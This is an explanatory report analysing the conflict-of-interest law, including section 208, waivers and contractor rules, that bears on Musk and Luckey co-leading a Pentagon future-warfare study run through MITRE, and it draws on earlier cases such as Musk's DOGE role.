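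Painter's comments on another case suggest how much could depend on the answer. POGO asked him about an official named Williams at the White House budget office who had a financial interest in Palantir. To avoid breaking the criminal law on conflicts, Painter replied, Williams would have to stay out of Golden Dome altogether, out of any other defense contract that Palantir could be part of, and out of rules for defense contractors in general. (He said this before POGO learned that there had been a sale of stock in May.)

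If Luckey had to meet the same standard for Anduril, he could do very little as co-director of a study of future weapons. But Painter was speaking about a different person in a different job, and the standard may not apply to Luckey if he isn't a government employee. The Pentagon can either call the two men employees and face questions about how they can lawfully take part, or call them contractors or volunteers and concede that they are leading a major study without the ethics duties of a public servant.

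The spokesperson's statement suggests that MITRE is a contractor carrying out a study for the Pentagon with some famous advisers. Amey rejects this. He told Obis that the Pentagon and MITRE are trying to present Meridian as "some kind of contractor-like service", and "that's not how the memo lays out the work of the committee". He thinks Hegseth set up an advisory committee and should have run it under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the usual law for such committees.

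Both sides can cite Hegseth's memorandum. He described a group of outside experts who would study a subject and propose solutions to the defense secretary, which sounds like a committee. But he also told Michael to commission the work through a partner organisation, which sounds like a contract. Hegseth's conduct on 30 September probably helps Amey more than the memorandum's wording does. He announced the leaders himself, from a stage, and a client who hires a research company doesn't usually pick the researchers and introduce them to the press.

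The watchdogs also object that the memorandum has no conflict-of-interest provisions. This objection is weak on its own, since Turse notes that the memorandum is only four paragraphs long, and the Pentagon could have put the rules in its agreement with MITRE instead. If it did, it could answer the objection by publishing that part.

Amey's aims are more moderate than some of the groups' press statements. He said the ideal outcome would be to slow the project down and make it follow federal law. He seems willing to accept a version of Meridian that includes contractors, as long as the public can see who they are, what they own and what they advise.

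### The case for the appointments

Much of the case for Musk and Luckey comes from Hegseth's speech. "The pace of war is changing faster than the processes to support it," the secretary said, and cheap computing and commercial factories have let many more countries and groups build precise, inexpensive weapons. He was arguing for the Autonomous Warfare Command, but the argument applies to Meridian too. If the Pentagon's planners are too slow to keep up, it makes sense to consult people whose business is building the new machines.

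Even Waldman, who has little good to say about any of the co-directors, accepts part of this. He grants that huge programmes spread over decades create problems, citing the F-35 fighter, which will cost nearly $2 trillion over its lifetime. He also expects drones to be important in future wars. Luckey shares both views and has acted on them, and Musk's company has become almost indispensable for space launches. Officials who have spent their careers on older programmes may not know which promises about rockets or autonomous aircraft are realistic.

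A conflict of interest may also be easier to correct for when everyone knows about it. Hegseth's staff know that Musk controls SpaceX and can discount his enthusiasm for satellites. They would find it harder to correct for a retired general with a quiet consulting contract, or a professor whose laboratory depends on one company's grants.

These are good reasons to listen to Musk and Luckey, but weaker reasons to put them in charge. The people running a study can interview a contractor, ask him for a paper or invite him to criticise a draft, while someone with no financial stake in the outcome decides what goes into the report. The Pentagon's supporters could reply that the co-directors' names will attract other talented people and force the services to pay attention. That may be true, but the co-directors' financial interests matter more if the services pay more attention to what they say.

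The argument about slow buying only partly applies to Meridian. The F-35 took decades partly because of how the Pentagon writes requirements, tests equipment and signs contracts. Hegseth said Meridian isn't about new policies, and a list of promising technologies won't by itself make any of those steps faster. The study can help the Pentagon choose better, but advice on buying faster would need a different study, which Musk and Luckey might do rather well.

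The strongest point in the Pentagon's defense is that officials have the final say on every purchase. A former official unintentionally gave this some support when he told Turse that he expected bureaucratic inertia to obstruct both of Hegseth's initiatives, even after Hegseth's repeated purges of senior officers. If he is right, Meridian's report could change very little, like many earlier studies.

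The protection is weaker than it sounds because the most senior of those officials is Hegseth, who chose the co-directors and called them three of the nation's best minds. That opinion leaves him poorly placed to notice when their advice is self-interested, and the lower-ranking officials who might notice work for him.

Hegseth said at Quantico that the Autonomous Warfare Command will have its own budget and its own authority to buy equipment. Gabe Murphy, an analyst at the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, told Turse that the purpose is to cut out oversight. Murphy's reading is hostile, since an organisation can have good reasons for wanting to buy quickly.

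## When the federal conflict-of-interest law binds an outside adviser

The main federal conflict-of-interest law, section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime for government employees to work on certain matters in which they have a financial stake. It covers employees who only give advice, but not people outside the government. The Pentagon hasn't said publicly whether Luckey is an employee or a volunteer for MITRE. If he is an employee, he could in principle go to prison for recommending that the Pentagon buy Anduril's aircraft. He could make the same recommendation as a MITRE volunteer without breaking this law.

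The maximum sentence for violating section 208 is a year in prison, or five years if the violation was willful. Only the Justice Department can bring a case, so the watchdog groups can't sue Musk or Luckey under the statute. The administration that chose the two men is unlikely to prosecute them for doing what it asked, but a later one could, because prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges.

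### Who counts as an employee

Section 208 expressly covers special government employees. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which writes the executive branch's ethics rules, specifies in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) that the government can take them on "with or without compensation". Musk therefore couldn't escape the law by declining a salary. A co-director could work every day of the study and stay within the 130-day limit. Musk has been a special government employee before, according to Washington Technology's *Musk's role as ‘special government employee’ raises ethics questions* (2025).

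Advisory committees can also include *representatives*, who speak for an outside group with a stake in the subject, such as airlines or farmers. The government expects representatives to favor their group, whereas a special government employee is supposed to give their own best judgement. Representatives aren't government employees, so section 208 doesn't apply to them. In 2005, OGE sent ethics officials guidance on telling the two apart, *Federal Advisory Committee Appointments*, presumably because agencies found it difficult.

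Musk and Luckey would be hard to classify as representatives. Hegseth introduced them as two of the nation's best minds, which suggests he wanted their own judgement. He didn't say Luckey would speak for drone makers or Musk for satellite companies, though their appointment papers, if they exist, might give them those roles.

The co-directors may instead work with MITRE and hold no government post. In that case, Section 208 doesn't apply, and any limits on them come from MITRE's contract and policies. A speech isn't an appointment, so a prosecutor would be taking a risk by basing a criminal case on the one in which Hegseth "designated" the three leaders. Their status may also depend on whether they carry out a government function under a federal official's supervision. Michael's job is to facilitate the study, which could mean supervising them or only handling logistics.

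### Disclosure and appearances

Special government employees generally have to report their finances, but the public may never see the reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure by Federal Officials and Publication of Disclosure Reports* traces the public reports to a law Congress passed after Watergate. Broadly, an official files one if they are paid above a certain level and work more than 60 days in a year. An unpaid adviser would probably file a confidential report instead, which would show the Pentagon's ethics lawyers, but not the public, how much of Anduril Luckey owns.

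Employees must also follow OGE's rule on appearances, *Personal and business relationships* (5 CFR 2635.502). Under this rule, employees should stay out of a matter if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality, unless an ethics official authorizes them to take part. The rule covers dealings with companies that the employee has a business relationship with or worked for within the past year. If Luckey had sold his shares and resigned from Anduril in August, the rule would still keep him away from its contracts, even though section 208 no longer would.

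This rule adds fewer restrictions to a broad study because it mainly covers matters with specific parties, such as a contract or an investigation. Employees with other concerns about their impartiality should still follow the same procedure. In one of OGE's examples, a Labor Department employee can keep helping to draft a safety law for all employers of five or more people, even though the law will cost their spouse's company money.

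| | Special government employee | Representative | Outsider with no government post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected to give | Their own judgement | An outside group's view | Whatever MITRE asks for |
| Section 208 | Applies | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Financial disclosure to the government | Usually a confidential report | Generally none | Generally none, unless a contract requires it |
| Rule on appearances | Applies | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

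### Taking part by giving advice

If Luckey is a special government employee, prosecutors would have to show that he took part "personally and substantially" in a matter. The statute lists recommendations and "the rendering of advice" among the ways of doing so, so the fact that Meridian awards no contracts is not a defense to this charge.

Under OGE's *Disqualifying financial interests* in the Code of Federal Regulations, people take part personally in a matter if they act directly or actively supervise a subordinate who does. Their part is substantial if it is significant, even if it doesn't decide the outcome. A single act at a critical step can be enough. Knowing about the matter or having formal responsibility for it is not enough.

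The Code of Federal Regulations gives an example of involvement that the law does not prohibit. A personnel specialist owns $20,000 of stock in a company that her agency is investigating for fraud. She may tell the investigators how many people they are allowed to hire, because staffing is peripheral to the investigation.

A co-director would easily meet the test by arguing for a type of drone in a meeting or editing the draft chapter on drones, but might not if he only lent his name to the study and showed up twice. The case against Luckey is weaker if MITRE's analysts actually write the recommendations, but advice counts even when someone else makes the decision.

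### Particular matters and broad policy

Section 208 applies only to a *particular matter*, such as a contract, claim or investigation. The term also covers any other deliberation, decision or action that focuses on specific people or companies, or on "a discrete and identifiable class" of them. It doesn't cover a choice between broad policies that affect a large and diverse group.

OGE's examples give a fair idea of where the line falls:

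- A regulation for meatpacking plants is a particular matter, but a safety regulation for every employer in the country isn't.
- Broad health care reform isn't a particular matter, but a limit on prescription drug prices is, because it focuses on pharmaceutical companies.
- Safety standards for trucks on interstate highways are a particular matter.

A class can be large and still count if its members have a recognizable business in common, as the many trucking companies do. In an opinion on the statute's history, the Justice Department similarly concluded that Congress didn't use "particular" to limit how many parties a matter could affect.

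A matter that concerns a class without naming anyone, such as the meatpacking rule, is a *particular matter of general applicability*. A contract with a single meatpacker is a particular matter *involving specific parties*. Section 208 covers both kinds of matter, but some of the exemptions apply to only one.

In OGE's most useful example for Meridian, an enemy invades an American ally and officials in Washington discuss how to respond. That discussion isn't a particular matter, because the officials have to weigh the interests of the whole of society. If they go on to discuss seizing a specific oil field, that part of the discussion is a particular matter. An official with shares in the company that owns the field could stay for the general discussion but would have to leave before the officials turned to the field.

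The Pentagon's best precedent is *18 U.S.C. § 208 and Development of Policy Options* (2005), in which OGE concluded that a government panel's proposed work on options for tax reform was not a particular matter. Like Meridian, the panel was to study a broad subject and offer advice. But nearly everyone pays taxes, while relatively few companies sell weapons, so the precedent probably protects a chapter on how war is changing better than one on what to buy.

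### Direct and predictable effects

The matter must also have a "direct and predictable effect" on the adviser's financial interest. An effect is direct if it has a close causal link to the decision, even if it takes years to occur, and predictable if there is a real rather than speculative possibility that it will happen. OGE's rules exclude effects that depend on speculative or unrelated events.

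This gives the Pentagon a reasonable argument, because a recommendation has to get past the services, Congress and usually a competition before it earns Anduril any money.

But OGE has considered a very similar case. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014), an engineer at a major Pentagon contractor joins an advisory committee that develops concepts for the next generation of laser-guided missiles, which his employer and several similar companies could work on. OGE concludes that because he owns $20,000 of his employer's stock, he may not take part in committee matters affecting his employer without a waiver or another exemption.

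Like Meridian, the engineer's committee is working on ideas long before anyone bids for a contract, and OGE evidently didn't think this made the effect on his employer too remote. The Pentagon could fairly argue that Meridian as a whole is different, because it studies all of future warfare while the engineer's committee studies one kind of missile. But that argument gets weaker if Luckey discusses the next uncrewed wingman.

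The size of the gain doesn't matter at this stage, so Musk's great wealth wouldn't help him.

The law still requires a gain or loss. In another example, an employee who owns most of a computer company is asked to judge bids for a library's search system. The employee must stay out if the company has bid, but can take part if only a competitor has, because any effect on the company is then indirect and speculative. By the same reasoning, Luckey could probably advise on biotechnology, which isn't known to be part of Anduril's business.

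The law also treats the interests of an employee's spouse, minor children and business partners as the employee's own, along with those of any organisation the employee serves as an officer, director or employee. An Education Department official who sits unpaid on a charity's board must stay out of the charity's grant application, even though the official would gain nothing from it. So to solve the problem, Musk would have to give up running SpaceX as well as sell his shares. If Safra Catz is a special government employee, her seat on Oracle's board creates the same difficulty, whatever she owns.

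### Waivers

An employee with a conflict can recuse themselves or get rid of the interest. If neither is practical, the official who appointed them can sometimes grant one of two kinds of waiver under Section 208(b).

The first waiver is open to any employee. The employee must fully disclose the interest, and the official must then find in writing that it is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of the person's work. OGE's rules allow the official to consider how much money the person could gain, the value of the whole holding and the importance of the person's role, but not statements about the person's good character.

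Musk could argue that the first of these factors favors him, since he is so rich that one more contract may mean little to him. The others count against him because his stake in SpaceX is enormous and he is helping to lead the study. This waiver would be even harder to write for Luckey, whose company makes almost only weapons.

The second kind is only for special government employees on a committee that falls under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The official reviews the member's financial disclosure report and certifies that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. The official can consider how unusual the member's qualifications are and how hard it would be to find someone similar without a conflict. Musk could plausibly qualify, because few people know as much about launching rockets cheaply, and most of the others probably also work for companies that sell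 launches.

The Pentagon can't use this easier waiver unless Meridian is such a committee. If it insists that the study is contractor work and the co-directors turn out to be government employees, they will need the harder waiver for any particular matter that affects their companies. The Pentagon would be safer if it either accepted that the committee law applies and granted waivers under it, or kept both men out of government posts.

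Both kinds of waiver must be granted before the work they cover. Meridian's members first met on the day Hegseth announced the study, so a waiver signed in October wouldn't excuse anything they did at that meeting.

Hegseth, or someone he delegated the job to, would presumably decide on the waivers. Officials must consult OGE when practicable and send it a copy of each waiver, but they don't need its agreement.

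Anyone can ask the Pentagon for a copy of a waiver, though the Pentagon may black out information that is exempt under the freedom of information law. A waiver for Luckey would show that the Pentagon regards him as an employee and describe his interest in Anduril. A reply that it had granted no waiver would be less informative, because he might not be an employee, or the Pentagon's lawyers might think the study is too broad to need one.

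### The exemption for committee members

Some committee members don't need a waiver. Under 5 CFR 2640.203(g), a special government employee on a committee covered by the Federal Advisory Committee Act can work on a particular matter of general applicability that affects their outside employer. The matter must not have a "special or distinct effect" on that employer beyond its effect on the whole class.

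A chemist at a large drug company, for example, can help write standards for AIDS vaccine trials even though the company is developing a vaccine, because every other developer will have to meet the same standards. Without this exemption, the government would find it hard to get advice from anyone who works in the industry.

The exemption covers the chemist's job but not any stock in the company. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Ethics Training for Special Government Employees* adds that the member must be an employee of the outside company, so some consultants can't use the exemption. The missile engineer is an employee, but he falls outside the exemption because he owns $20,000 of stock, and Musk's stake is about 30 million times as large.

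Separate exemptions cover small shareholdings. Under the 2009 edition of the rules, an employee could work on a contract while owning up to $15,000 of stock in the companies involved, but only if the shares were publicly traded. Anduril's aren't, so the exemption wouldn't cover any Anduril shares Luckey owned.

### An illustration with three recommendations

In this invented example, Helen Marsh is chief executive of Tarn Systems and owns a fifth of it. Tarn is one of three companies that make a certain long-range attack drone and the only company that runs a certain military satellite network. Marsh helps lead a study of future warfare and wants it to recommend that the Pentagon spend more on autonomy in general, buy thousands of these drones, and double the size of the satellite network.

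If Marsh is a special government employee, she can probably support the first recommendation. More money for autonomy could go to shipyards, software companies, universities or the Pentagon's own laboratories, and it might come out of almost any other part of the budget. That looks like a broad policy that affects a large and diverse group. But a prosecutor could argue that companies selling autonomous machines to the military are as identifiable a class as trucking companies.

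She should stay out of the second. Three drone makers are a discrete class, and the missile example suggests that OGE would find the effect on Tarn direct enough even though nobody has written a contract. Because she owns stock, the exemption for committee members doesn't cover her, and she would need a waiver to take part.

The third is the clearest case. Doubling the network would give Tarn more work, whether or not the report names the company. If the Pentagon would do this by expanding Tarn's existing contract, the matter arguably involves a specific party. Marsh would again need a waiver, which would be harder to justify because no other company shares the benefit.

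If she is a representative of the drone industry, section 208 doesn't prevent her from supporting any of the three. The other members know whom she speaks for and can discount what she says about drones. But the satellite network belongs to Tarn alone, so when she argues for it she is speaking for Tarn rather than for drone makers. The Pentagon might then have trouble explaining why it called her a representative.

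If she is an outsider working with MITRE, she can also support all three without violating section 208. She could even write the paragraph on satellites herself.

| Recommendation | Special government employee | Representative | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend more on autonomy in general | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Buy a drone that three companies make | Needs a waiver | Allowed | Allowed |
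| Expand a satellite network that one company runs | Needs a waiver that is hard to justify | Allowed, but the label looks wrong | Allowed |

The answers in the first column depend on both what Marsh owns and what she recommends. Suppose she were a salaried engineer at Tarn with no stock, serving on a committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. If thirty companies made the drone, she could probably recommend it under the exemption, as the chemist could with the vaccine standards.

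With only three makers, she probably still couldn't. A similar exemption for university employees on leave to work for the government uses the same test. In OGE's example, such an employee can't help design a jet propulsion grant program if their university is one of the two or three likely to win a grant. The program is open to every university, but in practice it has a distinct effect on those few.

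### Why a broad study may escape the law

It makes more sense to ask whether section 208 applies to each Meridian topic than to ask once for the whole project, and Hegseth's request for "actionable solutions" makes it likely that some topics will be quite specific. Pentagon lawyers could instead treat Meridian as one very large matter, the future of warfare, and conclude from the tax precedent that section 208 never applies to it. Marsh could then attend every meeting. That reading seems too generous, given OGE's oil field example.

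Painter's advice about the budget official with an interest in Palantir implies that the whole of Golden Dome, with its many contractors, is specific enough for the law to cover. If that strict view is right, and Musk is an employee without a waiver, he would have to leave the room whenever Golden Dome came up, and the study would lose his advice on a subject he knows unusually well.

Even on a strict view of the law, an adviser can comply by being vague. Marsh's lawyer might tell her to write that the Pentagon needs "far more uncrewed long-range firepower" instead of recommending the drone. This is closer to broad policy, so it is safer for her. It may also be worth nearly as much to Tarn, because an officer looking for a supplier will soon find the three companies that make the drone.

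Section 208 therefore works best late in the process, when officials are choosing between bids. If Musk and Luckey have no government posts, the law doesn't restrict them even at that stage, and only MITRE's safeguards would stop either of them from recommending his own company's products by name.

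## Whether contractor safeguards run by MITRE can manage the conflicts

MITRE could require Musk and Luckey to disclose what they own, limit what they are allowed to read, and have its own analysts reach the conclusions. These steps would reduce the conflicts, but the Pentagon hasn't said whether MITRE has taken any of them. MITRE would also have difficulty being strict with the co-directors, because it works for the Pentagon and Hegseth chose them himself. The contracting rules mostly bind companies the government has hired, and SpaceX and Anduril may have no contract for this study.

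### What MITRE is

MITRE runs six federally funded research and development centres, which do long-term technical work that government agencies couldn't do as well with their own staff or ordinary contractors. MITRE says the centres can't by law manufacture products or compete directly with industry.

That restriction makes it safer for the government to show these centres its plans. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for buying things, gives them more access to sensitive data than a normal contractor, including other companies' data. For example, an analyst comparing two drone engines needs test results from both manufacturers, and neither would willingly give them to a rival.

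In return, a centre must work objectively and independently in the public interest, and fully disclose its affairs to the agency that sponsors it. It must also stay free of *organizational conflicts of interest*, which arise when a company's other work could bias its advice to the government or give it an unfair advantage over competitors.

The Pentagon sponsors MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, which has worked on defense problems for more than 60 years and serves every branch of the armed forces. MITRE describes the center as having "no commercial conflicts of interest". It is the center most likely to be managing Meridian, though The Dispute Index reports only that a MITRE-operated center manages the study.

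MITRE's claim is credible about its own business, because it sells no drones. But some of the people who oversee MITRE have outside interests. A week before Hegseth's speech, MITRE announced a new trustee, Jonathan Moneymaker. He chairs the boards of LeoLabs, a space-tracking and missile defense company, and the American arm of Kongsberg, a Norwegian defense manufacturer, and sits on the board of Attalon, which makes laser systems (Jamison, 2026, *Jonathan Moneymaker Joins MITRE Board of Trustees*). Space and lasers are both within Meridian's scope. Trustees don't normally write studies, and nothing suggests that Moneymaker has worked on this one, but MITRE's safeguards ought to cover its trustees as well as its prominent guests.

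MITRE's independence from the Pentagon is more doubtful. HigherGov lists a ten-year contract for the National Security Engineering Center, awarded without competition in September 2018. The entry names the buyer as the Army and Air Force Exchange Service, which runs shops on military bases, so it probably contains at least one error. If the dates are right, the contract ends in 2028 and MITRE will want another. That makes it riskier for its analysts to annoy the defense secretary than to annoy Anduril.

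### What MITRE does in the study

The Pentagon and MITRE have outlined the division of work but left out most of the details that matter for conflicts of interest.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the three leaders | Hegseth |
| Choosing the other members | Unclear |
| Managing the study | A MITRE centre, according to the Pentagon |
| Calling the meetings and setting their agendas | Unclear |
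| Writing the final report | A MITRE centre, according to the Pentagon |
| Paying the members, if anyone does | Unknown |
| Having members sign conflict or secrecy agreements | Unknown |

In their complaint, the watchdog groups CREW, Public Citizen and POGO describe a larger role for Pentagon officials, alleging that the department's leaders created and direct the Meridian group. Both accounts could be partly right. MITRE's staff might arrange the meetings and draft the chapters while Michael decides what they cover. MITRE would then have little say over the choices that could most help a co-director's company.

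Whether MITRE pays Luckey as a consultant matters because paid work usually comes with a contract. MITRE could write conditions into that contract and end it if he broke them. If he is a volunteer, MITRE can hold him only to whatever he signed, and the public doesn't know whether he signed anything.

As of early December, neither MITRE nor the Pentagon appears to have published their agreement for the study, the members' agreements or the text of the safeguards. The Pentagon could release a blank copy of the form members sign, if there is one, without revealing anything about future weapons. The public would learn more from that than from the spokesperson's assurance that safeguards exist.

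### Three kinds of organizational conflict

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints from companies that lose contracts, divides organizational conflicts of interest into three kinds, and a study like Meridian could produce all three.

*Unequal access to information* means that a company's government work gives it useful information that its competitors can't get. Suppose General Atomics gives MITRE confidential figures on what its uncrewed jet costs to build. If Luckey reads them, Anduril could set its next bid just below its rival's likely price. MITRE's special access makes this danger worse, because a co-director might see data through MITRE that no competitor would give him directly.

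*Biased ground rules* arise when a company helps write the terms of a competition it later enters. The study might recommend that every military drone use a common standard for sharing data. If the technical details in the classified annex matched Anduril's software, other companies would have to rebuild theirs before they could bid.

*Impaired objectivity* means a company has to judge its own work or a competitor's. If the study compared AI models for classified networks, Musk would help grade Grok against OpenAI's models. He might do it fairly, but OpenAI would have little reason to believe so.

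The FAR's long-standing rule against biased ground rules is narrower than the example about data standards suggests. It covers companies that help prepare a *work statement* (the description of what the winning bidder must do) or whose material leads to one "directly, predictably, and without delay". Meridian's report would normally have to go through the services and at least one budget before anyone wrote a work statement, so a contracting officer could reasonably decide that the rule doesn't apply to the report.

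There are also exceptions, including one for work statements that more than one contractor helped prepare. The Pentagon could try to use it for Meridian because the panel includes so many companies. But the exception seems a poor fit, since several drone makers can easily agree on terms that favor their industry.

### Which version of the rules applies

The federal rules on organizational conflicts of interest are changing. In December 2022 Congress ordered clearer regulations, with definitions and examples. In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the entire Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), to cut it down to what statutes require and what officials consider essential. Agencies began using the new text part by part, before the formal rulemaking was complete.

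MITRE may still be working under the older text. A contract normally keeps its original clauses unless both sides agree to change them, and a 2018 contract long predates the rewrite. But the Pentagon could have commissioned Meridian under a newer agreement, and outsiders can't tell which wording MITRE must follow without seeing that agreement.

The wording of the rules may matter less than who can waive them. Under the older text, the head of an agency can waive the rules on organizational conflicts by finding in writing that applying them wouldn't be in the government's interest, and can delegate that decision to a senior official. At the Pentagon, that authority ultimately rests with Hegseth.

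### Whether the usual remedies would work

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. MITRE could ask every member for a list of their holdings and print a summary in the public report, next to the chapters each member worked on. This would be most useful for the less famous members, since Musk's role at SpaceX is already widely known. Disclosure would help readers discount a biased chapter, but it wouldn't remove the bias.

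Non-disclosure agreements bar people from passing on what they learn, which works reasonably well for a MITRE analyst with a friend at Anduril. They restrain Musk much less, because he runs SpaceX and could use the information in his own decisions there without telling anyone. MITRE could also require him to use the information only for the study, but it would struggle to prove a violation.

A *firewall* separates people within a company, so that the team advising the government doesn't share files with the team writing the bids. SpaceX could separate its engineers this way but not its chief executive, who oversees both teams. Anduril could in theory keep Luckey away from its bids during the study and for a year afterwards, though it would lose its founder's help on the products he knows best.

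Even a perfect firewall wouldn't prevent impaired objectivity. GAO considers firewalls nearly irrelevant to this kind of conflict because the whole company benefits from biased advice, whichever team gives it.

A barrier inside the study looks more promising. MITRE could give the co-directors published research and general briefings, and let only its own analysts see rivals' data and the services' unannounced plans. The analysts would then test the co-directors' ideas against that restricted material. This would protect General Atomics fairly well, but the study's leaders would know less than its staff, which Hegseth probably didn't intend.

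Recusal would have to be very broad. Going by what SpaceX sells or has tried to sell, Musk would have to leave the discussions of launch, satellites, missile defense, drone swarms and military AI. Luckey would have to leave several of the same discussions and any on uncrewed aircraft. Gingrich would lead much of the study alone, and Musk and Luckey would rejoin him for biotechnology.

Painter's advice about Williams, the budget official, was nearly as broad. Williams's interest was his wife's Palantir stock, which POGO valued at between $2 million and $10 million. At SpaceX's May valuation, Musk's stake in the company was worth more than 60,000 times the higher figure. Following the advice would still have left Williams much of the defense budget to work on, but a co-director who leaves most of the discussions can't direct much of the project.

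MITRE could instead give each chapter a lead author with no stake in the subject and limit the co-directors to written comments, which it would publish with the report. The study would still have most of Musk's knowledge of rockets, and readers could see what he had asked for. But Hegseth would have to accept Musk as an adviser rather than a leader.

The strongest remedy is to temporarily bar an adviser's company from competing for the things he recommended, which largely removes the financial motive for biased advice. This could work for uncrewed wingmen, where Anduril has a capable rival. It would work badly for rocket launches because SpaceX has almost no capable rivals, so banning it might hurt the Pentagon as much as it hurt Musk.

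Any ban also has to be in place before the advisory work starts. If the Pentagon had asked Musk in September to give up two years of new satellite orders in return for a 120-day advisory role, he would almost certainly have said no. The Pentagon could then have interviewed him as a witness and found someone else to lead. Imposing the ban now would be harder, since SpaceX could fairly complain that nobody had mentioned it when Musk agreed to serve. MITRE couldn't impose it, because the Pentagon's contracting officers decide who may bid.

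### Who must follow the rules and who can enforce them

MITRE's duties come mainly from its contract, which the Pentagon enforces. The Pentagon could reject the report, withhold money or, in an extreme case, stop sponsoring the centre. Officials seem unlikely to do any of this over a conflict that the defense secretary created by choosing the co-directors.

The members' duties are less certain. Besides its rules on organizational conflicts, the older FAR has a rule on personal conflicts among contractors' employees who help the government decide what to buy. The contractor must collect financial disclosures from these employees, keep them off work in which they have a conflict and have them sign non-disclosure agreements. If Luckey works for MITRE and the rule applies to him, MITRE should have asked him to disclose his financial interests when he started.

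The rule might not cover an unpaid volunteer like him, though, because it applies to employees and some self-employed subcontractors. The Pentagon could also argue, as it could under the criminal law, that the study is too broad for the rule to apply.

SpaceX and Anduril have duties under their existing contracts, but those contracts are for products such as satellites and drones. Unless the companies have signed something for the study, the conflict rules will mostly affect them later, when they bid for new work. Contracting officers must look for organizational conflicts before they award a contract. If an officer learned that Luckey had read General Atomics' cost figures, the officer could exclude Anduril from a competition between the two companies or require some other protection for General Atomics.

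A competitor may be the most independent enforcer of the conflict-of-interest rules. A company that loses a contract can protest to GAO or sue in the Court of Federal Claims, and General Atomics would have a strong motive and good lawyers. The watchdog groups can't do this, because only companies with a direct economic interest in a contract can protest its award.

But a protest can't remove a sentence from Meridian's report, and it can't begin until there is a competition, which may not happen until 2028. General Atomics would also need hard facts, such as a record showing when Luckey opened a particular file. Meridian has published no records of its activities, according to POGO, so a rival may never learn that Meridian had the file.

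## How earlier conflicts of this kind were handled

Musk had a similar conflict of interest in 2025, when he advised the government on spending cuts while running SpaceX. The White House relied on him to stay out of anything that affected his companies. That summer the Army commissioned several technology executives as officers and gave assurances about conflicts of interest. Some years earlier, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired two government advisory bodies while investing in technology.

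In all three cases, officials or spokespeople said the advisers would follow the rules or already had. Outsiders mostly couldn't check, because the advisers' financial disclosures stayed confidential. Nobody has shown that any of them gave biased advice, but the public never got the documents that might have settled whether they did.

### Musk at the Department of Government Efficiency

President Trump made Musk a special government employee in early 2025 and told Congress that Musk headed DOGE. Musk remained chief executive of SpaceX, which had received about $3.3 billion from unclassified federal contracts over the previous 12 months, according to Defense One's *Ethics concerns surround Musk's dual role as defense CEO, federal employee* (2025). One ethics expert told Defense One that Musk's DOGE work might violate the criminal conflict-of-interest law.

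In early February the White House said Musk would identify his own conflicts of interest and recuse himself when necessary. Any employee has to do some of this, since nobody else knows everything they own. But an ethics lawyer normally reads the employee's financial disclosure and warns them what to avoid. The White House didn't publish any such advice to Musk, though it told The Washington Times (2025) that he had followed the law.

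Reporters and rival companies couldn't check that claim against a list of Musk's holdings, because special government employees like him don't have to file a public disclosure (Sludge, 2025). On 1 May 2025, 21 House Oversight Democrats asked the White House counsel to provide Musk's disclosure and the written decision that his conflicts were too small to matter by 15 May. They also wanted Musk to file a public report, as senior officials do.

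The lawmakers slightly overstated their case when they called the written decision "legally required", because Musk needed a waiver only if he worked on a particular matter that affected his companies. If he had stayed out of all such matters, there would have been no waiver to hand over. A reply saying so would still have been useful, because the lawmakers could have compared it with what he did at each agency.

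#### The Pentagon visit of 21 March

On 20 March, The New York Times reported that the Pentagon was about to brief Musk on its plans for a possible war with China. Such plans involve some of the military's most closely guarded secrets, according to *Elon Musk's Pentagon visit sparks more questions about his access* (Myre, 2025). Trump and Hegseth denied the report. Musk met Hegseth the next day. When a reporter asked Hegseth what they had discussed, he answered, "Why would I tell you?" Several outlets reported that the meeting was unclassified, according to *Elon Musk visits Pentagon after bombshell reports* (Axios).

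Whether anyone meant to show Musk the war plans is still disputed. *Elon Musk holds unprecedented Pentagon talks, wants leakers prosecuted*, a Reuters story republished by Fidelity, reports that Musk was also due to meet members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in a secure room, but that this meeting didn't take place after the controversy. If news coverage of the war plans caused the change, a leak did more to limit Musk's access than any ethics rule is known to have done.

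Trump himself then made the critics' argument, saying that he wouldn't show the plans to a businessman and that Musk, who has businesses in China, "would be susceptible, perhaps, to that". He was talking about a foreign interest rather than SpaceX's sales to the Pentagon, but the same reasoning applies because a person can be loyal and helpful and still have interests that make it unwise to show him certain things. Hegseth, who was standing next to Trump at the time, told the military services eighteen months later to be ready to connect their research to a study that Musk helps to lead.

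The day before the visit, Hegseth announced the cancellation of $580 million in contracts and grants as part of the DOGE campaign. None of the cuts affected SpaceX, according to The Intercept's *DOGE's Pentagon Budget Cuts Don't Touch Elon Musk's SpaceX*. The Pentagon didn't tell The Intercept whether Musk and Hegseth had discussed Musk's companies, and SpaceX didn't answer either.

The fact that the cuts spared SpaceX is weak evidence of favoritism. Most of the cancelled work that Hegseth highlighted involved areas like diversity and reducing ships' carbon emissions, which he opposed anyway. SpaceX also entered the military launch market by offering lower prices than its rival, so an honest cost-cutter might well have spared it, as a biased one would have. Without records of who proposed which cuts, outsiders can't tell whether favoritism played a part.

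#### The letters and what came of them

On 8 April 2025, Gerald Connolly and Stephen Lynch wrote to the Pentagon's acting general counsel to ask what the department was doing to keep Musk away from information that would give his businesses an advantage over competitors (House Oversight Democrats, 2025). They also asked for a list of every matter in which his businesses had an interest, and gave the Pentagon until 22 April to answer. Four days before the letter, SpaceX had won $5.9 billion of Space Force launch work running through 2029.

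On 1 May, 42 Democratic lawmakers wrote to the Pentagon's acting inspector general, asking for a review of how the department was choosing contractors for Golden Dome (Office of Rep. Casar, 2025). They wanted to know what part, if any, Musk or anyone from DOGE or SpaceX had played in writing the requirements. They also asked the inspector general to refer the case for criminal investigation if Musk had used his position to win work for SpaceX.

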